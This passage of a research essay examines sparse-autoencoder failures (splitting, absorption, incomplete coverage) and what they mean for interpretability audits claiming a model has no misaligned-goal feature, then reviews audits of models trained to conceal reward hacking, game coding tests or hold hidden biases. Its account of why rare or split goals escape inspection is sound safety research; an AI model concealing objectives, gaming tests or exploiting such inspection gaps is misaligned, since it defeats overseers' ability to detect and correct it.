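$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the absorbed code is impossible, because the child can't fire when its parent is off. Absorption can still happen if "short" has a different parent or none. During training, the SAE therefore moves inactive children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly. It also uses a nested loss like the Matryoshka one.

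On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 from 32 to 80, the Tree SAE had about as little splitting and absorption as a Matryoshka SAE and much less than a Top-K SAE. It also reconstructed the activations better than both. Its main drawback was that it had more dead latents, which never fire.

The same experiments exposed a weakness in the common method of finding hierarchies by looking for latents that fire only when another one does. A latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared to be the child of a latent for time words, such as "today" and "morning", because the time latent fired weakly on those political words, even though the two concepts are unrelated. Peng and colleagues also relied on joint firing when they searched for hierarchies without labels, so some of their pairs may be meaningless too.

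### Penalising similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep an ordinary SAE and add a penalty for latents that seem to share a concept. For each latent $i$, the method finds the latent $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity (or zero if it is negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations on every token in a batch.

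In a batch of 100 inputs with the usual frequencies, the faithful code has 25 parent activations and 5 child activations, all of strength 1. The absorbed code has 20 parent activations of strength 1 and 5 child activations of strength 1.41. An L1 penalty favours the absorbed code, as before. The sum of the two lengths in the C2R penalty is $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.2$ for the faithful code and $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.6$ for the absorbed one, so the C2R penalty favours the faithful code.

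The factor $\rho^2$ makes a much bigger difference here, because it is zero for the faithful latents, which are at right angles, and 0.5 for the absorbed ones. Most of the benefit might therefore come from discouraging similar directions, which an earlier design called OrtSAE already does. The comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is consistent with this. Each row averages five runs with 65,536 latents, of which an average of 100 are active per token.

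| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Average similarity to nearest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 |

C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without reducing reconstruction quality, whereas the Matryoshka SAE slightly reduced it. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE and its apparent improvement on splitting are both smaller than the uncertainty in the averages being compared.

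Jin and colleagues found an absorption rate of 0.19, almost the same as in the BatchTopK row, when they trained on The Pile, the text collection that Bussmann and colleagues used. The earlier BatchTopK SAE, for the same layer and with the same number of latents, had a rate of 0.49 with 40 active latents. These were separate experiments, but the comparison suggests that raising L0 alone can remove more than half of the absorption.

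The results also vary between models. On Llama-3-8B, C2R reduced the absorption rate from 0.147 to 0.041. On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary SAE's rate was already 0.007. Absorption may be rare in that model, or the spelling test may work poorly at the chosen layer.

### A feature count that levels off

If splitting is only a fault of training, the number of features that an SAE finds should stop growing at some point. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this on a network with 64 neurons that had learned three small logic tasks with four input bits each. The number of meaningful features was therefore limited. They trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents with an L1 penalty and counted "effective features":

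$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation. Ten equally active latents give $F = 10$.

With a penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising at every size they tried, which they attribute to splitting. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

The levelling-off shows that growth need not be endless, at least in a small network with a known task. But the measure gives little weight to rare latents. If 100 further latents shared 1% of the total activation equally, they would raise the count of 10 only to about 10.8. A dictionary could therefore keep adding rare latents after $F$ had nearly stopped changing. The plateau also shifts with the design of the SAE, as Bereska and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not an absolute count.

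This result can be reconciled with the evidence from language models, where sparser codes split and absorb more, if the penalty can be either too weak or too strong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument that L0 can be too high or too low. A weak penalty lets many redundant latents share one feature, while a very strong one forces a single latent to represent several. But nobody has found a similar plateau in a language model, and until someone does, the toy result is weak evidence about whether a language model's list of concepts is short enough to read.

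### How far to trust the gains

The drop in absorption is too large to be due to chance. Over the five runs, the rate was 0.191 ± 0.024 for BatchTopK and 0.036 ± 0.007 for the Matryoshka SAE. However, almost all the evidence on real models comes from first-letter tasks, and a lower absorption rate doesn't guarantee that a latent misses fewer cases. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two. Reporting recall for the repaired dictionaries directly would be more informative.

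A low absorption rate can also come with a worse dictionary. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only the nearest ones, the rate fell to 0.026, but the average similarity to the nearest latent rose to 0.57, far above that of an ordinary SAE, and reconstruction got worse.

Low similarity doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and if you picked 65,536 random directions in that space, the average similarity between each one and its nearest neighbour would be about 0.09. OrtSAE and C2R come close to this value. Their latents are less redundant than those of an ordinary SAE, but we can't tell from the score whether they are atomic features.

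The repaired SAEs also do well on broader benchmarks, and these have problems. Chanin, who also led the original study of absorption, audited six quality tests from *SAEBench*. The audit left out the absorption measure because it diagnoses one specific fault. Two of the six tests failed badly:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether switching off one category's latents affects only that category. At some settings, scores fell as the SAE trained for longer. At the standard setting, they had no correlation with how well the SAE's directions matched the true features in artificial data.
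- In Spurious Correlation Removal, researchers switch off latents to remove a bias from a classifier. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Bussmann and colleagues cite large gains on both tests as evidence that Matryoshka latents separate concepts better, but that evidence is now weak. C2R's improvement on the first test was 0.018, but scores for one Gemma SAE varied so much across random seeds that a difference between two single scores would have to be at least 0.039 to be reliable. The audit also undermines some evidence on the other side, because Leask and colleagues used a test like the first one to argue that larger dictionaries isolate categories less well.

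The benchmarks can distinguish very different designs to some extent, but they can't yet show how many levels a Matryoshka SAE should have. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with different numbers of nested levels, using three random seeds for each. Scores differed reliably between the versions on only 7 of 34 measures, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, the best version was different for each seed.

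Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE can score well without learning much. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B but kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values. The probing test predicts a property from one latent. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks that other facts about the subject stay the same.

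| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 160 | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed close to its random start was also almost as easy to interpret as the fully trained one, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. These results seriously undermine the use of high scores as proof that an SAE has found the network's features.

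The results are less damaging to SAEs themselves, because none of the baselines is entirely random. In the baseline that keeps directions close to where they started, "close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a feature it has learned. The SAE with a fixed decoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and it did much worse at editing and reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They didn't test for absorption, and doing so on the same baselines would be a useful check on the repairs.

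They also tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, the Matryoshka SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly common ones, while a Top-K SAE recovered 43%. This shows that a design can be good at preserving general concepts and still miss most rare ones. It doesn't test absorption, because independent features have no hierarchy for nested dictionaries to represent.

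### What a repair would show about the network

The absorption rate at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B can be 0.49 or 0.05 depending on how the dictionary is trained, even though the network is the same. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a fixed list of concepts, and neither is much of the splitting. Critics of feature lists need other evidence, such as continuous concepts or dictionaries that differ but work equally well.

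The lower absorption rate of Matryoshka SAEs is not evidence that the network has a definitive list of concepts. A Matryoshka SAE would tend to learn a separate "starts with S" latent even if the model's own feature for "short" already includes the spelling, because a direction that many words share helps a small dictionary reconstruct the activations for all of them. It would do so even if no later layer used that direction separately.

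Each repair also depends on an assumption about features. Matryoshka SAEs are based on the assumption that general concepts belong in small dictionaries, the Tree SAE gives each latent at most one parent, and C2R is based on treating similar directions as a sign of redundancy. The last assumption could be wrong for the days of the week, whose directions overlap heavily in at least some models. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the C2R penalty may suppress distinct features with fairly similar directions.

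Agreement between training methods that make different assumptions would be better evidence about the network. If Matryoshka SAEs with different nested sizes, Tree SAEs and C2R all found the same latents, those latents would more likely come from the network than from any one training objective. The published comparisons mostly rank these methods by benchmark scores and do not check whether their dictionaries match.

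Early results from Matryoshka SAEs are mixed. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that the design still doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every run. They trained one on Gemma-2-2B seven times in succession, each time keeping the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token. Of about 65,000 latents, 197 were selected in both of the last two rounds. The selection favoured latents with a large effect on prediction, so 197 is not a count of the model's real features. The rounds also weren't independent, because each started with the encoder directions selected in the previous round and kept them fixed. Training several SAEs separately, then testing whether the model's later layers use the latents those SAEs share, would avoid both problems.

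## What a claim that no misaligned-goal feature exists has to assume

Suppose an inspector trains an SAE on a model, reads the texts on which its latents fire, and finds nothing that looks like a misaligned goal. The inspector concludes that the model has no misaligned-goal feature. This absence claim is about the model, but the inspector has looked only at the SAE's dictionary, so the claim depends on four assumptions that connect the dictionary to the model.

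| Assumption | What has to be true | Findings that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | If the model represents the goal, so does the dictionary | Small dictionaries lack features that larger ones have, and every SAE leaves some reconstruction error |
| Recall | The goal's latent fires when the goal is at work | Absorption makes a general latent silent on some of its cases |
| Recognition | Someone who reads the latent's texts would see what it represents | Splitting and composition put a concept under unexpected labels |
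| Exhaustion | The inspector checked every latent | A dictionary can have tens of millions of latents |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes similar conditions for "enumerative safety". This is the hope of splitting a model into all its features and inspecting each one for danger, and it goes back to Elhage and colleagues. It would require interpreting every unit accurately and being confident that the method had missed nothing.

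The four assumptions have to hold together. If each holds with probability 0.9 given the others before it, the inspection finds an existing goal with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Let $p$ be the probability, before the inspection, that the model has such a feature, and let $d$ be the probability that the inspection would find it. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result:

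$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

If the prior probability of a misaligned goal is $p = 0.1$ and an inspection would detect such a goal with probability $d = 0.66$, a clean inspection lowers the probability from 10% to about 4%. With $d = 0.99$, it falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are only illustrations, since researchers can measure $d$ only on models whose hidden aims they already know.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

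Leask and colleagues showed that small dictionaries of small models are incomplete, and the same is true of much larger ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough when asked, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would have taken much more compute than training the model.

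The boroughs without a latent may still have been represented in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Some of the missing 40% may therefore be concepts that the dictionary represents through a combination of latents, which is more a problem of recognizing the concepts than of covering them.

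Reconstruction error is a more direct sign of poor coverage because it is the part of the activations that no latent accounts for. The three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could lie outside the dictionary. A higher percentage would be reassuring only if the variance were spread over many directions, and in some models it is not.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at certain tokens. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, the total unexplained share is

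$$u_{total} = w\,u_{dominant} + (1-w)\,u_{rest}.$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is about 0.9989 and $u_{rest}$ is 0.33, which gives a total of about 0.0004. The SAE therefore appears to explain 99.96% of the variance, even though it misses a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. Training the SAE with that direction removed, then adding it back afterwards, reduced the remaining error by 34% in this model but by less than 5% in the other models tested. These SAEs had only four latents per dimension, and larger ones would probably miss less.

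*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides what SAEs fail to reconstruct in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model into absent features, a linear part and a nonlinear part. SAEs have more trouble learning the nonlinear part than the linear one, which suggests that it contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would find. The nonlinear part still matters, because the model's predictions get worse in proportion to the size of this error. Even a larger dictionary may therefore never capture something that the model uses.

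Explained variance also doesn't reliably indicate what share of the features an SAE has found. In one of its tests on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues' study used 3,200 equally common features. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the features had a close match among its latents. A Top-K SAE recovered almost all of the features.

Coverage also depends on the training text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs without any text in the model's chat format. Many latents fired on conversations anyway, but training gave the SAEs no examples of a feature that is active only in conversations. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained for a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. Someone worried about a model's conduct as an autonomous programmer would therefore do better to train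 the SAE on transcripts of that work.

None of this helps if the model pursues a goal without representing it, as Smith's bacteria do.

### Why a rarely active goal is the hardest case

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 words from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They counted how often each word appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. Common words nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not.

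A latent counts as live if it fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three SAEs, a concept had a better than even chance of having a latent once its frequency exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents, some 80 times as many, to have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The training text would probably have to grow in proportion.

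A goal might affect a model's behaviour only when the model has a chance to alter its own training data. Ordinary text contains few such situations, so an SAE has almost nothing to learn the goal from. If the goal is active on one token in a billion, with strength 1, omitting it adds only $10^{-9}$ to the SAE's average squared error. Yet in a service that handled a trillion tokens a day, the goal would be active about a thousand times a day.

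This problem would remain even if atomic features existed. According to the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, growing dictionaries find the most common atoms first, so a rarely active goal would be among the last found. The goal would be on the list of atoms, but the list could still be too long for anyone to reach it.

The evidence about frequency comes from single words, but a goal could be active through long stretches of text, which would make it easier to find, up to a point. If a goal were active at the same strength on every token, the SAE's decoder bias could supply it, and no latent would have to represent it. If it were active exactly when the model's assistant persona was, SAE training could not separate the two. SAEs should therefore best cover goals that turn on and off fairly often.

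### When more test cases add nothing

Besides reading labels, an inspector can run the model on tasks that might bring out a goal and watch whether a suspicious latent fires. This test depends on the latent's recall. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption may make latents unreliable for this kind of use, where someone needs to be confident that a latent fully tracks a behaviour such as deception.

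Their own evidence came from spelling, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall for latents on any subject. For each latent, they collected 15 texts that activated it, had a language model write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. For Gemma-2-2B, average recall was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Recall also fell as SAEs got larger in all seven designs they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which do well on the absorption test.

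Some latents did much worse than the averages suggest. Of the 1,347 tested latents with high interpretability scores in one million-latent SAE, 82 fired on at most half of the matching texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave 83% of the real examples the same rating, so poor writing by the language model does not explain the failures.

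Recall for a goal could well be lower than these averages. Tian and colleagues left out latents that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens or that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. These filters removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs, and would probably have removed a latent for a rarely active goal that depends on a long context. Ten texts are also too few to reveal infrequent misses, since a latent that misses 1% of its cases has about a 90% chance of firing on all ten.

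Suppose that the latent for a goal has a recall of 0.8 and that the inspector has five cases in which the goal is at work. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five escape is

$$(1 - 0.8)^5 = 0.00032.$$

Five cases would then be more than enough. But absorption produces systematic misses. The "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short", no matter how many more sentences containing "short" are tested. If recall $R$ varies between kinds of case, and all $n$ test cases are of the same kind, the probability that all of them are missed is the average of $(1-R)^n$ over the kinds. This is at least as high as the probability for independent misses with the same average recall.

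| Test cases of one kind | Independent misses | Recall 0.88 on nine tenths of kinds, 0.08 on the rest | Every kind always or never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.066 | 0.2 |
| 20 | about $10^{-14}$ | 0.019 | 0.2 |

In the last column, more cases of the same kind add nothing. If a latent for deleting log files had absorbed a general latent for avoiding oversight, five tests with log files would provide no more evidence than one. Tests of different kinds would help, but an inspector who doesn't know how the dictionary has divided the concept can't be sure which tests count as different.

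The inspector could also record every latent that fires. That record would include the latent for deleting log files, but its label would cover only log files, so the inspector would still have to recognise what else the latent contributes.

### Telling a goal from a concept

A misaligned-goal feature would be hard to recognize even without splitting or composition. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, power-seeking and treachery. Elhage and colleagues had expected such latents in any model that represents the world, so a claim that no misaligned-goal feature exists has to mean that no such latent is part of a goal the model pursues.

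The texts that activate a latent seldom show whether it represents a misaligned goal. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for harmful AI could be active because the model is explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. To distinguish that case from a goal, an inspector has to know when the latent is active and what later layers do with it. Shah and colleagues expect advanced chat models to have many concepts about how their actions affect users and what users believe. Most of these concepts would be harmless or useful, and identifying a malicious one might require understanding the model's algorithms as well as its concepts.

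Splitting makes the labels narrower. A San Francisco latent in the SAE with a million latents became two latents in the next larger SAE and eleven in the largest. If a misaligned goal split in the same way, each piece might look like an ordinary activity. Composition has the opposite effect because it puts several concepts under one label. A component related to a misaligned goal could be as easy to overlook as the "starts with E" direction in the Einstein latent.

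### Reading twelve million latents

A person spending one minute on each of the 12 million live latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work, to cover one layer of one model. Language models can read the latents much faster, but if they wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, people would still have 12,000 to check.

Reading a random sample of latents can't rule out a misaligned-goal feature. If 10,000 randomly chosen latents are all harmless, the inspector can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of the dictionary is harmful, but that could still be 3,600 latents. If only one latent represents the goal, the chance that the sample includes it is about 1 in 1,200.

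Inspectors could instead start with the latents that matter most to the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the predictions. In GPT-2, on average about 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another random seed. Many of these latents were pieces of the dominant direction, which each SAE had divided up differently. Removing that direction before training raised the share of top latents with a match to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Even if the ranking is reproducible, a goal that is seldom active would rank low because it has little effect on average predictions.

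### A complete list does not have to be unique

Someone could accept everything said earlier about dictionaries that disagree and still defend absence claims. Ruling something out requires a complete list, even if other lists would be equally good. An inspector with a complete inventory of a warehouse can confirm that it contains no explosives, whether the inventory is sorted by shelf or by supplier.

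This is right about coverage. Suppose that two dictionaries both rebuild the activations exactly, and that a later layer reads the activations along some direction $v$. Ignoring the bias terms, what it reads is

$$v \cdot x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(v \cdot w_i) = \sum_j g_j(x)\,(v \cdot u_j),$$

where $f_i$ and $w_i$ are the activations and directions of one dictionary, and $g_j$ and $u_j$ are those of the other. Either dictionary contains everything the later layer receives. Disagreement between random seeds would therefore be no reason to think that a complete dictionary had left out a goal, although no SAE for a real language model has reached an exact reconstruction.

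The comparison with a warehouse fails when an inspector has to recognize a misaligned goal. Two inventories of a warehouse list the same objects, but two dictionaries can divide the same activations into different features, and an inspector reads those features one at a time. For example, a model might have the goal of hiding errors from inspectors, and represent both whether it is talking to an inspector or a customer and whether it is reporting an error or hiding it.

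| Dictionary | Its four latents | What fires when the model hides an error from an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| By property | inspector; customer; reports an error; hides an error | "inspector" and "hides an error" |
| By combination | inspector and reports; inspector and hides; customer and reports; customer and hides | "inspector and hides" |

Both dictionaries are complete. In the second, the texts that activate one latent are all about hiding errors from inspectors, so that latent would at least attract attention. The latents in the first represent only concepts that any capable model should have, and the goal shows up only in which latents fire together. Checking every pair for such patterns is impractical, since 12 million latents form about 72 trillion pairs.

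A single latent can reveal a goal more clearly than a combination of latents. For example, a coarse dictionary might have one latent for gaining access to other computers, while a finer one splits it into latents for installing software, requesting passwords and copying keys. The goal is easier to see in the coarse dictionary. The best decomposition depends on the goal, which the inspector doesn't know.

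Small details of training can decide which decomposition an SAE finds. Delisle and Tan show that a Top-K SAE can reconstruct an isolated dominant direction exactly in infinitely many ways. For GPT-2, adding a small penalty on activation strengths raised agreement between runs on the 50 most important latents from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction error and the number of active latents changed by less than 1%. Measures of completeness would hardly have distinguished these dictionaries, although their most important latents were very different.

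Theory does not yet show which decomposition is the network's own. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, notes that the classical uniqueness results do not apply to real networks, because their features tend to occur together. Even a unique list of atomic features might not reveal the goal, because the goal could be a combination of those features, as it is in the dictionary by property.

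The best response is probably to check several SAE dictionaries of different sizes and designs, since clearly finding a misaligned-goal feature in any one of them would refute the claim that none exists. Finding none in several dictionaries is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because SAEs trained on the same text tend to miss the same rare features.

### States that a probe cannot tell apart

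Some of these difficulties follow from a simple fact about measurement. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, considers a probe $p$ that reads a model's internal representation $\phi(s)$ of an input $s$. If the probe gives different readings for two inputs, their representations must differ:

$$p(\phi(s_1)) \neq p(\phi(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(s_1) \neq \phi(s_2)$$

If a probe can give the same reading for two different representations, you can't tell from equal readings whether the model distinguishes the inputs. For example, a probe that reads only the "starts with S" latent in Gemma-2-2B gives zero for both "short" and "table", but the model can tell that their first letters are different.

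Reading all of an SAE's latents at once does not remove the problem. On any one input, the code contains only the values of the $k$ active latents, and each value is a linear function of the $n$-dimensional activation vector. At least $n - k$ independent directions therefore leave all $k$ values unchanged. Moving the vector a small enough distance along any of them doesn't switch any latent on or off, so the code stays the same. In Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions and 100 active latents, there are at least 2,204 such directions. The movement appears only in the reconstruction error, which has no labels.

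Mahran's result means that finding no distinction with a probe proves the model makes none only if the probe preserves everything in the representation. It does not show that a goal is likely to lie in these directions, or even that the model uses such small differences. An inspector who uses a sparse code has to argue from the probabilities of coverage and recognition instead, and nobody has good estimates of either.

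Shah and colleagues reached a similar judgement on practical grounds. They wrote that interpretability would have to provide high confidence to be a major part of the case that a model is safe, and that it seemed "very far from achieving the level of confidence required". They called enumerative safety "extremely ambitious and likely unachievable with current techniques". They wrote this in 2025, before several of the repairs to SAEs. Those repairs greatly reduce absorption in spelling tests but provide no estimate of how many features remain unfound, so the judgement still seems right.

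### Claims that survive

More limited claims avoid most of these assumptions by naming the dictionary, the inputs and the concept. For example, an inspector could report that two people read the texts for all 16,384 latents of a particular SAE and found no latent whose texts were mainly about hiding information from a user. This report would not rule out anything the SAE missed, so it does not have to assume coverage or recall.

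A claim about a set of inputs can go further if the inspector has labelled examples of the concept. Suppose that a linear probe for hiding information has a recall of $r$ on examples it has not seen, and that it stays silent on $n$ transcripts drawn at random from the model's normal use. With 95% confidence, the share of transcripts that would set off the probe is below about $3/n$. Since the probe catches only a share $r$ of true cases, the share that contain the concept is below about

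$$\frac{3}{nr}.$$

With 3,000 transcripts and a recall of 0.8, the bound is 0.00125, or one transcript in 800. It is valid only for transcripts from the same source, and only if the probe's recall is as high on real cases as on the labelled ones.

A claim can also be limited to particular latents and a particular task. If setting a group of latents to zero does not change the model's answers on the task, those latents probably have little influence on it. This is close to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind, a claim that deception features play no part in certain circuits, but it applies only to the inputs tested.

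Shah and colleagues think that even techniques that provide little confidence can be useful in an evaluation, and a limit of one in 800 could help someone decide how closely to monitor a model. But that limit can't rule out the rarest goals. To show by the same method that a concept appears in fewer than one transcript in a billion, the inspector would need about 3.75 billion transcripts without an alarm.

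## What feature searches have found in models known to lie or to have a hidden objective

When researchers find nothing suspicious in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether the model is harmless or their search missed something. They therefore test their methods on models whose lies or hidden objectives they already know about. They train a hidden objective into a model or put a model in a situation where it is likely to lie. The results give a rough estimate of how often a search succeeds, and sometimes show which of the four assumptions behind a claim that something is absent failed.

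### Four teams and one planted objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known test. Researchers trained a model to have, and conceal, an objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

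This shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but the score alone does not show how much SAE features contributed. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to data. The teams therefore differed in data access as well as tools, and the data could account for much of the gap. The audit study also introduced a technique that needs no SAE, in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In that role, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide as the assistant. The score is not evidence about splitting or absorption.

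### Ten latents out of 2.1 million

SAE features had a clearer role in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

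To find out what had changed, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents for the model's middle layer. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the harmful training and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested each of the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. They ended up with ten latents whose directions made the original model misaligned when added and made the retrained models behave better when subtracted.

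The most influential latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model in the main experiment from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning of misalignment, because the latent was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code, while the model's score on the misalignment test rose above zero only when 75% did.

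This is strong evidence that a dictionary can contain latents that help to cause misaligned behaviour, and that researchers can find them. But Wang and colleagues found them by comparing the model with an earlier version of itself, not by reading through the dictionary. The SAE had learned the toxic persona latent from ordinary text, so an inspector who came across it in the original GPT-4o would have had little reason for alarm. Two of the other nine latents are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", which don't suggest misalignment.

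They also knew what behaviour they were trying to explain and had prompts that reliably produced it. When they ranked the latents using only the training examples, the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100. They do not know whether the steering step would work for a behaviour that nobody has identified. They describe their study as a fairly easy audit, partly because the harmful training was brief and narrow, so its effects stood out.

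Splitting may have shaped the results. Separate latents cover sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech and sarcasm in fiction, and their directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with the satire latent did produce factual errors. A smaller dictionary might have had one broad latent for all of this, but Wang and colleagues did not test that, nor did they test for absorption. The ranking found several of the related latents at once, so splitting is not known to have made the search miss anything.

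### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One planted objective is not enough to estimate a success rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit to it.

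The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the test model and use one additional tool. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write many text openings for the test model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

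SAE features gave little benefit for any type of test model. The SAE tool ran the test model on 50 general prompts and showed the agent the most active latents, after filtering out those about grammar and those that did not fit together. It did make a large difference for one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation:

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| SAE latents | 8 |
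| Activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words) | 14 |
| Many replies with a chosen beginning | 15 |
| Many texts to continue | 15 |

The SAE tool returned latents for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example to show what SAEs can do, so it is not typical. Even so, three other tools did better.

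Their account of the failures is more useful for judging claims of absence. One model writes code that passes tests by storing the expected answers. The SAE tool showed the agent a closely related latent, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Absorption does not explain this miss, because a relevant latent fired and the agent failed to work out what it implied. A broader latent for cheating on tests might have been easier to interpret, but nobody checked whether splitting had removed one.

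Another model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. None of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped expose this behaviour. The SAE tool used general prompts, which probably never triggered it. If they didn't, even a perfect dictionary would not have revealed it.

The SAE also came from the original Llama model, so it may have lacked a latent for anything the later training created. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes addressing this kind of gap by training one dictionary on several already studied models, then a second on whatever the first cannot reconstruct in a new model. The planted objectives in its tests include promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The second dictionary makes new features easier to find, but someone still has to interpret them.

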